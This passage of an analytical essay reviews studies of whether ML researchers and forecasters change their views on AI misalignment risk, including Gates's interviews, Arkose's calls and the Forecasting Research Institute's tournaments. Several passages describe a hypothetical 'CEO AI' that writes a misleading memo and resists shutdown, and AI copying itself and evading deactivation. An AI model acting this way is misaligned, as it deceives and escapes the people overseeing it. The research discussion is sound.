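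This is some evidence against the most optimistic version of Bensinger's view. If the argument met a high burden of proof, and researchers doubted it only because they hadn't heard it, a page or two by a famous AI scientist might have made a visible difference. Some of the readers' comments also point to Page's explanation. One reader complained of drama without evidence, and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows better than to extend a line on a graph into the future. These readers understood what they read well enough to object to it, and more of the same would probably not have persuaded them.

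But the test was too weak to refute Bensinger. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If individual changes of opinion typically vary by one point on the five-point scale, the average changes in two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.6 of a point to stand out from chance, and few texts move experts that far in one sitting. Respondents were told to expect less than five minutes of reading. Nobody checked whether they had followed the argument, and nobody answered their objections. Only the Russell excerpt was really about misalignment, so most of those who read a warning were not shown the argument that Bensinger says researchers haven't heard.

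Field's before-and-after ratings are a stricter test than asking people whether their views changed. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that after a three-minute presentation 79% of respondents said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said much more. The respondents were not ML researchers, and they were judging their own change of mind. People who have just heard a warning may say it affected them because that seems to be the expected answer.

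The experiment also left out the social side of Bensinger's explanation, which is that researchers keep quiet because they are unsure what their colleagues will think. Reading a text alone does not reduce that uncertainty. A proper test of his view would give researchers much more time with the argument, and preferably a person to argue with.

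## The case that conversation changes some minds

In February and March 2022, three years before Field's survey, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers one at a time about risks from advanced AI and answered their objections. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, gave them more time with the argument than Field's survey did. When Gates wrote to them that summer, about half of those who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is good evidence that ML researchers will discuss the misalignment argument if asked politely, but weaker evidence that discussing it makes them more worried.

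### Ninety-seven interviews

According to the project's overview page, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five on recommendation. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) describes cold-emailing people, paying them to take part and talking to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers' median age was about 30, and they included 38 doctoral students but only three full professors.

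Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about the world in 50 years. Gates then turned to AGI, loosely defined as AI that could replace people in all current jobs, including scientist and chief executive. The researchers were asked to imagine telling a "CEO AI" to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Someone would have to turn those wishes into mathematics that a system can optimize, which nobody does well at present. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

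The second argument continued the story of the CEO AI, which notices that its plans keep failing because people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves things out, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Gates asked about the argument that very intelligent AI would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it off or limiting it, and that this too is dangerous. The first argument is close to premise 2 of the misalignment argument, and the second combines premise 3 with part of premise 4. Field later drew the statements in his survey from these interviews.

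Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the first argument valid, while 40 never did and two gave no answer. For the second argument, 55 called it valid, 36 never did and six gave no answer. These counts favor the arguments because they include anyone who ever said "valid", even if that person also said "invalid". At some point, 58 people called the first argument invalid, so at least 18 said both. Many of them were evidently thinking aloud, and a survey that allowed only one answer would not have shown this.

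Thirty of the 55 interviewees who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment. About half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who knew it. This gives some support to Bensinger's side, since many researchers found the argument reasonable as soon as someone explained it. But nearly half of the newcomers did not accept it, even after a friendly, well-prepared person explained it and they had time to ask questions.

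Some people also changed their answers about AGI. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, mostly because they could not see it coming from current progress. Nine of them also gave a date, ranging from within 50 years to more than 200 years away. Gates's team checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation than the denial, which suggests the speaker had reconsidered. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT appeared, when GPT-3 was the usual example of a capable language model, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest.

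### What the researchers objected to

In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript Gates published, a computational neuroscientist doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI. The neuroscientist said rapid progress was weak evidence because "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so growth that will soon level off looks at first like growth that will continue. Gates replied that DeepMind and OpenAI had got results from larger models that Gates would not have expected, and might keep doing so without understanding why. The neuroscientist agreed that the results were extremely impressive but stayed skeptical, and admitted that a preference for other kinds of work might be a bias. Later progress has weakened this objection, though progress may still level off.

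The same person "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, and doubted that a society or even a single company could ever settle on what a CEO AI should aim for. But they were not alarmed, because they thought that if society collapsed in the next 50 years, "climate change, pandemic or nuclear war are much more likely" to be the reason. Eleven of the 97 interviewees compared the risks in a similar way. An alignment researcher would reply that the risks add to one another, and that far fewer people work on the risk from AI. That is a reasonable answer to someone who puts that risk at a few percent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks it is close to zero.

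Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was the bigger problem. The neuroscientist worried that people would use AI for "a huge number of nefarious things like governmental surveillance", and for automated weapons. The usual reply is that the problems are separate, since a well-meaning company could still build a system with the wrong goal. This is true, but solving alignment would not reassure these interviewees and might worry them more, because an AI that did exactly what its owner intended would be a better tool for a dictator than an unreliable one.

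Another common objection was that ordinary development would solve the problem. Some interviewees expected researchers to deal with alignment as they went along, and others said companies would test a system before letting it run anything important. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had heard the same view from ML colleagues. His *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) is a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, which the Skeptic begins by claiming that alignment gets easier as models get smarter. Schulman mostly sided with the Advocate but thought the Skeptic made some decent points.

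Gates (2022) gave the standard reply in a talk at Stanford that June, using the example of the boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon to collect points. People normally fix such faults by trial and error. But a system that can plan ahead has an incentive to avoid being shut down if its goal is even slightly wrong, so humanity "may only have one shot" at getting the goal right. The reply depends on the second argument being correct, so someone who rejects both arguments has no reason to accept it. The 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell ended in much the same standoff.

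Interviewees who said that alignment need not be perfect were disputing the same step. People work every day with colleagues whose aims differ a little from their own, hardly any of whom would resort to sabotage. Thorstad's distinction between having some reason to resist and resisting whatever the consequences applies here. An alignment researcher can answer, as Bengio did to LeCun, that the room for error shrinks as a system becomes more powerful. This is plausible, but it makes the danger a matter of degree, so "one shot" is too strong.

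Other interviewees pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Companies and governments pursue bad goals all the time without ending civilization, which suggests some limit to the harm. Gates also replies to this in his talk, arguing that an AI, unlike a corrupt official, could copy itself, buy more computing power and rewrite its own code. Whether these abilities would remove the limit depends on how quickly the AI could use them and who was monitoring it.

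The two most common objections to the second argument were that designers would not choose an objective that creates such incentives, and that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight. Gates agreed that well-aligned systems would avoid the problem, but saw little sign that companies had the economic incentive to ensure alignment. Many interviewees assumed that somebody else, whether society, the government or the leading companies, was dealing with the problem. That assumption is more a reason not to act on the argument than a reason to think it wrong, and it can be answered fairly directly by pointing out how few people work on alignment.

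### The follow-up

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, leaving out the 11 who had already agreed to share their transcripts. Eighty-two replied (95%). Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Even if the other 15 researchers were all unaffected, these groups make up 43% and 12% of the original 97.

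A lasting effect can go in either direction. Someone who left the interview with a better argument against AI risk could truthfully have answered yes. Among the people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Gates's team took this to mean that even unconvinced researchers found the discussion interesting. It also means that the 51% does not measure how many people became more concerned.

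At the end of the conversation, Gates also asked some interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 (41%) said yes. That figure is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. Of the 19 people who said no and later answered the email, seven reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, though it may have been only a new topic to think about.

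Gates did not send the email to a control group of similar researchers who had had no interview, or who had talked for an hour about some other aspect of AI. The months in between were also unusually eventful. In April and May 2022 companies announced the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, which could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimated date for a weak form of AGI much earlier. A researcher who was thinking more about AI in July could easily have credited the interview for a change partly caused by the news. The researchers were also answering the friendly interviewer who had paid them, which may have encouraged polite answers.

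The figures on who accepted which argument have a different weakness. One person did most of the transcript labeling, with some help from Gates. Nobody checked all the labels, and the labelers could see the interviewees' other answers. Another judge might have counted fewer than 55 people as accepting the argument. The two follow-up figures don't have this problem, since the interviewees gave those answers themselves.

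People's stated intentions were a poor predictor of what they later reported doing. Gates got answers from 55 interviewees about whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were interested on some condition, usually that they could learn more or find a specific research question. Thirty said no at some point, often because they had other priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. None of the 13 interested people was among the 12 who took a new action. Eleven of the 13 had answered the email, and if each had the same 15% chance of taking a new action as everyone else, all 11 would answer no about one time in six. The result may therefore be chance, or people may have expressed conditional interest because it was an easy way to end the conversation.

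The new actions are still the most impressive result. Even half of that 15% would be a lot for one conversation with a stranger. However, the question allowed only a yes or no answer, so reading a paper counted as much as starting a project.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions without planning a study. As a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, before he helped found Apollo Research, he had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other doctoral students. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) includes quick chats, group meetings and talks in that count. At two gatherings of ML doctoral students, with about 150 and 200 people, he stood beside a poster inviting questions about AI safety.

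Most people were more open than he expected. Many thought AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars, and they worried much more about governments misusing AI than about unintended behavior. After some discussion, they became less dismissive of the worry about unintended behavior.

People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he began with human extinction. He came to think this was understandable, because he reacts the same way when someone tells him that fertilizer will end civilization and he can't think of how it would happen. He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answers. He would describe how good GPT-3 was, ask people to imagine a similar system in ten years, and then ask what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it. This often persuaded them that somebody should work on the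 problem.

Hobbhahn's conversations seldom led academics to work on AI safety themselves. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that many academics did not consider AI safety a serious field. They were more willing to describe their existing topic as safety research than to change it, a temptation he admits to having felt too. A concrete link to their current work helped most. He would suggest reward design to someone who trained agents by trial and error, or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to someone who built neural networks. Academics also took papers seriously, even unreviewed ones, when they would have ignored a blog post.

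Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers were worried. He had been treating his own view as settled, which made him less willing to hear criticism, and nearly every conversation had felt like a failure because nobody changed careers afterward. He compares listening to that kind of pitch to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Once he stopped pushing, his listeners were free to reach their own conclusions, and he learned more from them. They pointed out gaps in his reasoning and showed him academic work on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known about. So his conversations are a good example of engagement. Few of them produced a convert, but he knows of some people who entered the field after talking to him.

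Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive in Hobbhahn's conversations, though he spoke to only a handful. He suggests that their status depends on their current field, that they had little reason to defer to a student, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. In Gates's interviews, age made little difference, and researchers with more highly cited work were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. Gates interviewed only three full professors, however, so neither sample is large enough to show much about senior researchers.

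Gates thought that established researchers would need more careful conversations than students, because they have worked out their views in more detail and a new idea has to fit with more of what they already believe. Gates warned young effective altruists not to assume that most people in the profession were like them and only needed to hear the right argument. In Gates's experience, the relationship mattered as much as it does in therapy, and it helped to be friendly, well informed and clearly part of the same academic world.

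### What researchers liked to read

A conversation takes an hour of somebody's time, but a good essay can reach thousands of people. Later in 2022, Gates and the ML researcher Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to ML researchers. They gave eight short texts and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each item, agreed with it and found it informative.

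The ML researchers liked the opening posts of "More Is Different for AI" best. In them, Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, explains how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Gates's own Stanford talk and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, ahead of Schulman's dialogue and "Of Myths and Moonshine", the piece by Russell that Field later used. An essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy did badly, and a recorded talk by Carlsmith did worst, though Gates and Burns thought both were excellent and effective altruists often recommended them. The ML researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

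The results are useful for choosing what to send a colleague, but the study was a small pilot. Participants saw all the material in the same set order, so one item could have affected how they rated the next. One of the two organizers had made the item that came second. Most importantly, Gates and Burns did not ask whether anything had changed the participants' minds. The ratings can't show this, because someone can enjoy an essay and agree with all of it because it contains nothing new to them, or dislike Carlsmith's talk and still worry about it for a month.

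### Is it honest to choose arguments for their appeal?

Readers on LessWrong noticed that the text the researchers liked best made the least controversial claims. Steinhardt's opening posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader concluded that the researchers objected to the content of the less popular texts rather than the presentation. If that is right, alignment researchers who send out only the best-liked texts will win agreement to a different, weaker claim. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, because it discusses existential risk at length and was still well liked. Perhaps it helped that the talk was about what other ML researchers thought.

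The writer Kaj Sotala defended starting with uncontroversial material. He suggested that claims that fit a person's existing views may get them thinking about the subject, and that after some months they might be more willing to consider the risk of extinction or might even work out the argument themselves. His first version mentioned propaganda, which alarmed another participant, who wanted people to choose arguments for being true rather than convincing. A technique that works equally well for true and false claims does not help its audience tell them apart. The participant also expected people recruited this way to be bad at alignment research, which requires noticing weak arguments.

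Sotala replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and he removed the reference to propaganda. He said he would be happy for skeptics to approach him the same way, starting with points he already accepted. He thought it more respectful to draw attention to a topic than to push people toward a conclusion, since they might think about it and decide he was wrong. He rejected a third person's argument that there was too little time left for a strict rule of honesty and that people should use whatever arguments were most convincing.

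Much of this dispute goes away if one asks what the speaker has left out. In a separate discussion, the blogger behind Nintil sensibly proposed that an argument's premises should be more plausible than its conclusion. That discussion began with a newcomer who had read about an AI that turns the world into paperclips and about sudden explosions of intelligence, and had dismissed the whole subject as stupid. The newcomer reconsidered after reading Nintil's version of the argument, which relied only on an AI's speed, memory and skill at planning. Leaving out a doubtful premise that the argument doesn't need is honest, and it makes the argument stronger because fewer steps could fail.

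Leaving out a premise that the argument needs is different. Suppose a student hears that neural networks are hard to understand, finds this interesting and takes up interpretability. She has accepted part of premise 2 but nothing about systems that resist correction. No one has deceived her, as long as her recruiter answers honestly when she asks what the work is for. Hobbhahn did roughly this, generally leaving out extinction unless someone asked about it. But the student should not be counted as someone who accepts the misalignment argument. Advocates who avoid the steps that people dislike will also never learn what is wrong with those steps, and so lose the benefit MIRI hoped to get from talking to a technical audience.

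Tailoring a message to its audience raises the same question. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, found that left-leaning academics responded to algorithmic bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship and military misuse, and conservatives, somewhat surprisingly, to the risk of extinction. These may all be real concerns, but someone won over by talk of unemployment has not heard the misalignment argument, even if they now speak favorably of AI safety.

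### Predicting who would listen

Gates hoped to learn from the interviews which researchers were worth approaching. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes spending more than 40 hours on graphs and correlations before giving up on publishing the full reasoning. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). This suggests that people's answers were not random, but it doesn't help an organizer decide whom to email, because the interview has to happen first.

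Little else predicted whether the interview would matter to researchers months later. Gates found that neither their expectations about AGI nor their opinion of the two arguments did. It was easier to predict who would accept the arguments at the time. Researchers rarely worried about AGI unless they believed it would eventually happen. Those in reinforcement learning and statistical inference were more sympathetic than those in computer vision, and those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic than others.

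That last correlation, −0.37 between a university's rank number and acceptance of both arguments, deserves caution as evidence that the best researchers are worried. The table it comes from compares a dozen measures of opinion and behavior with about 30 personal characteristics, making more than 360 pairs. Seventeen passed the usual test of statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. In that many comparisons, a result as strong as the one for university rank would turn up by luck roughly half the time. Gates pointed out that the figures were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and called the findings on subfields chaotic and not to be trusted.

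Gates did agree with Hobbhahn on one practical point. When researchers were asked whether they would work on alignment, they seemed to take this as asking whether they were free to add a project close to their existing work. A general philosophical case would not help them with that, but a list of specific problems might.

### Arkose

Gates founded a nonprofit, Arkose, to hold such conversations on a larger scale. At its launch, Arkose offered reading lists for professors, doctoral students and people in industry, along with individual calls for mid-career ML professionals. The calls began in December 2023, and Arkose reported that it had made 161 by the time Gates handed the organization over to Victoria Brook.

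A typical call combined discussion of the argument with career advice. The caller introduced the large-scale risks, connected them to the person's own research and suggested papers, jobs or sources of funding. When someone asked how this worked with people who had not sought out the subject, Arkose replied that it often helped to stress that AI safety was a serious field, with papers at leading conferences and support from funders. Hobbhahn's doctoral students had worried about the field's standing. In an earlier reply to the same person, Arkose had estimated that 46% of the people it spoke to after a cold email had known nothing about AI safety beforehand, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments.

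The results Arkose reported were good and changed little over time. Of the first 86 people to give feedback, 79% expected the call to speed up their involvement in AI safety, most of them by three months or less. Only three people reported a significant change of direction. After 223 calls, 77% of 115 respondents expected a speed-up, and still only three had reported a significant change of direction.

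By June 2025 Arkose had held 311 calls, averaging 37 minutes. In its closing announcement, it reported that 78% of the people who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 41% of those called are known to have said this. They also answered right after the call, when they could only guess what they would do. Nearly all of them had a single call, although Gates thought that established researchers change their minds through a longer exchange.

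Recruitment also limits the conclusions. Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 ML professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. People who accept an invitation to talk about AI safety are probably more open to it than those who don't respond. Gates's interviewees also chose to take part, but Gates offered them money, which may have brought in more people with no interest in the subject. Arkose's figures are therefore best read as measuring how well a call helps someone who is already curious. They provide very little evidence about firm skeptics. The question was also about involvement, so a person could say yes without having changed any belief.

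Arkose ran out of money in 2025. In its appeal for funds, it had asked for at least $200,000 to pay for another 300 to 800 calls, or roughly $250 to $670 per call on top of its remaining savings. Some funders had said it was close to their standard, but most gave little or no explanation for turning it down. Arkose guessed that funders feared poor outreach might put senior researchers off the subject. It has since closed. Gates had already moved to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, where, according to the profile *Vael Gates*, Gates went on to plan the content of its events.

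A reader of the closing announcement asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research among the people it called. Arkose had sent them a form after six months, and they reported various concrete steps. It released only summary figures to protect their privacy, so outsiders cannot check whether the calls led to any alignment research.

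## The case that well-informed people still disagree

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The skeptics in the second study spent a median of 80 hours on it, far longer than any of Gates's interviews, and by the end they could explain their opponents' case well. The two studies are the best evidence that people can understand the misalignment argument well and remain skeptical, although few of these skeptics were ML researchers.

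### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular danger or superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of near-term world events had proved unusually accurate. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, some about the next few years and others about the period to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

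The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the groups differed most over AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

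Some readers and participants thought that the two sides had barely engaged. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote several of them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on its second study. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had never met the extinction argument before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought people were underrating AI, said he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Another participant noticed that discussion fell off as the tournament went on.

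### Scoring the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

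| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' greater accuracy about AI progress does not necessarily make them more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and in climate technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

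The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Even a clear correlation would have been limited evidence about the misalignment argument, because the AI questions were about how capable the systems would become. They cover part of premise 1 and give no evidence about which goals such systems would have.

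### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its second study, which ran through April and May 2023, partly to find out whether the tournament's critics were right. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers matched them with 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first candidates. The researchers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

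They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's annual output below $1 trillion or its population below one million for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition because it leaves out a future in which billions of people survive but hold no power.

The skeptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's "Most Important Century", a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The researchers paid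 participants by the hour, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

At the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. The median concerned participant put it at 20%, down from 25%. The rise among the skeptics is doubtful evidence of persuasion, because their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

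Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, so nearly all the narrowing came from their side. Three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were beginning to take an interest, and the extinction statement appeared as the study was ending. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing AI development now seemed more likely. Another had thought harder about regulation, which the discussions may have prompted. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think an AI takeover more likely than an outright existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Few if any participants in either group seem to have changed their minds mainly because an opponent convinced them.

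This may be normal for such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* looked at how scholars felt after joint studies with their opponents and found that they rarely gave up their original theory. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify, such as saying that each theory had evolved a bit. But those scholars were usually testing their theories on data they had collected together, whereas the AI forecasters had no experiment to run, and the outcome they cared about was up to 77 years away.

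### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the study, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that extinction would require many separate failures in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. They also expected people to solve the alignment problem or at least keep AI under control. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case in almost the same terms. One of them, under the alias Pascal, wrote, "Killing everyone is _really_ hard."

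The skeptics described the concerned side's case about as well. They listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence. Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.20%, wrote from the concerned side's point of view and complained that skeptics had offered "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern".

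Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. "Moderate" seems fair, because a person can list an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not.

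The preparation was also uneven, since the skeptics had a reading list and access to outside specialists, while the concerned participants had no similar course in the case for skepticism. The study is therefore a better test of whether learning more about the argument makes skeptics worry than of whether learning more about the objections reassures people who already worry. Field's survey had partly supported unfamiliarity with the argument as an explanation for skepticism, but it cannot explain much of these skeptics' doubt after 80 hours.

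### How to measure a crux

The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each event they estimated how likely it was, and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely the catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. They could do this because the estimates of a consistent forecaster have to fit together. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe, then

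P(U) = P(C) × P(U, given C) + P(not C) × P(U, given not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average back to the starting point:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

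The participant's possible later estimates have to average out to the current 25%, because someone who expected the news to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. The event is still informative, since the participant expects to end up somewhere other than 25%. The researchers score an event by the share of the uncertainty it would remove on average, so one that settled the matter would score 100%. They use a logarithmic scale because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a more important change than going from 15% to 18%. The event in the example scores about 5%, which was typical of each concerned participant's best question. The typical figure for the skeptics was nearly 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to remove.

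The same arithmetic limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their estimate. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Even open-minded people who are strongly skeptical will therefore rarely be able to name a likely event that would make them very worried.

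Several events that people often argue about were irrelevant to the median member of both groups. Two examples were average American economic growth of at least 4% a year until 2030 and a set of four peer-reviewed demonstrations, in different fields, of AI models pursuing instrumentally useful goals. The median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that researchers would publish these demonstrations, but one concerned participant said they would not be very difficult to produce. A skeptic said they would only mean that people would not trust AI to act on its own. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these forecasts, and different wording might have made the question matter more. Still, the answers give little reason to expect that a few more laboratory demonstrations will settle the argument.

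### The best crux and the 22.7-point gap

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

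The researchers illustrate its effect with Blake, the skeptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. They started 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

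A finding that models had these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. They would come closer only if testers found nothing. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the event into a single probability of about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, however, and on that scale this crux, the best anyone found, removes 5.35% of the disagreement. They express this as a drop of about 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48.

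Blake moved unusually little for a skeptic. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would. So the skeptics had named evidence that would change their minds substantially. The calculated result was so small because they thought this evidence was unlikely to appear, and because even 1% is far below 25%.

This result is also to be expected, because two people who could settle most of a dispute with one question about the next seven years would probably have found that question already. However, the researchers did not ask how participants would react to several surprising events together, so the combined effect of different cruxes might be much more than 1.2 points.

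### Whose change of mind would matter

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most if the median superforecaster from the tournament came to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, said their estimates of the risk had halved.

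Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would not adjust their estimates at all if alignment researchers changed their views. One of them, Gus, said that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't persuade him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. The concerned group would give some weight to a change among the superforecasters, but much less than to one among alignment researchers. If one side's experts publicly changed their views, the groups could therefore end up further apart.

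Relying on trusted colleagues can be reasonable. Rosenberg et al. think participants mostly assumed that if people whose reasoning they respected changed their minds, those people must have learned something important. But two well-informed groups can then hear the same arguments and still disagree, because each is waiting for people on its own side to change their minds first.

### Different starting points

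The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the dispute often stemmed from broader disagreements about the world, beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction look very unlikely. The concerned participants tended to start from the disappearance of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world.

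The difference was clearest in their forecasts of economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But both groups were divided internally on what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others thought that AI this productive would have to be fairly controllable.

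A history of slow change is usually a good guide to the future. In the tournament, a simple rule that nothing would change beat the typical individual forecaster, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. The rule does badly when something new happens quickly, as with AI test scores, which rose faster than the superforecasters predicted. So a skeptic can point to many failed predictions of upheaval, and a concerned participant can answer that expecting little change has already led to wrong forecasts about AI.

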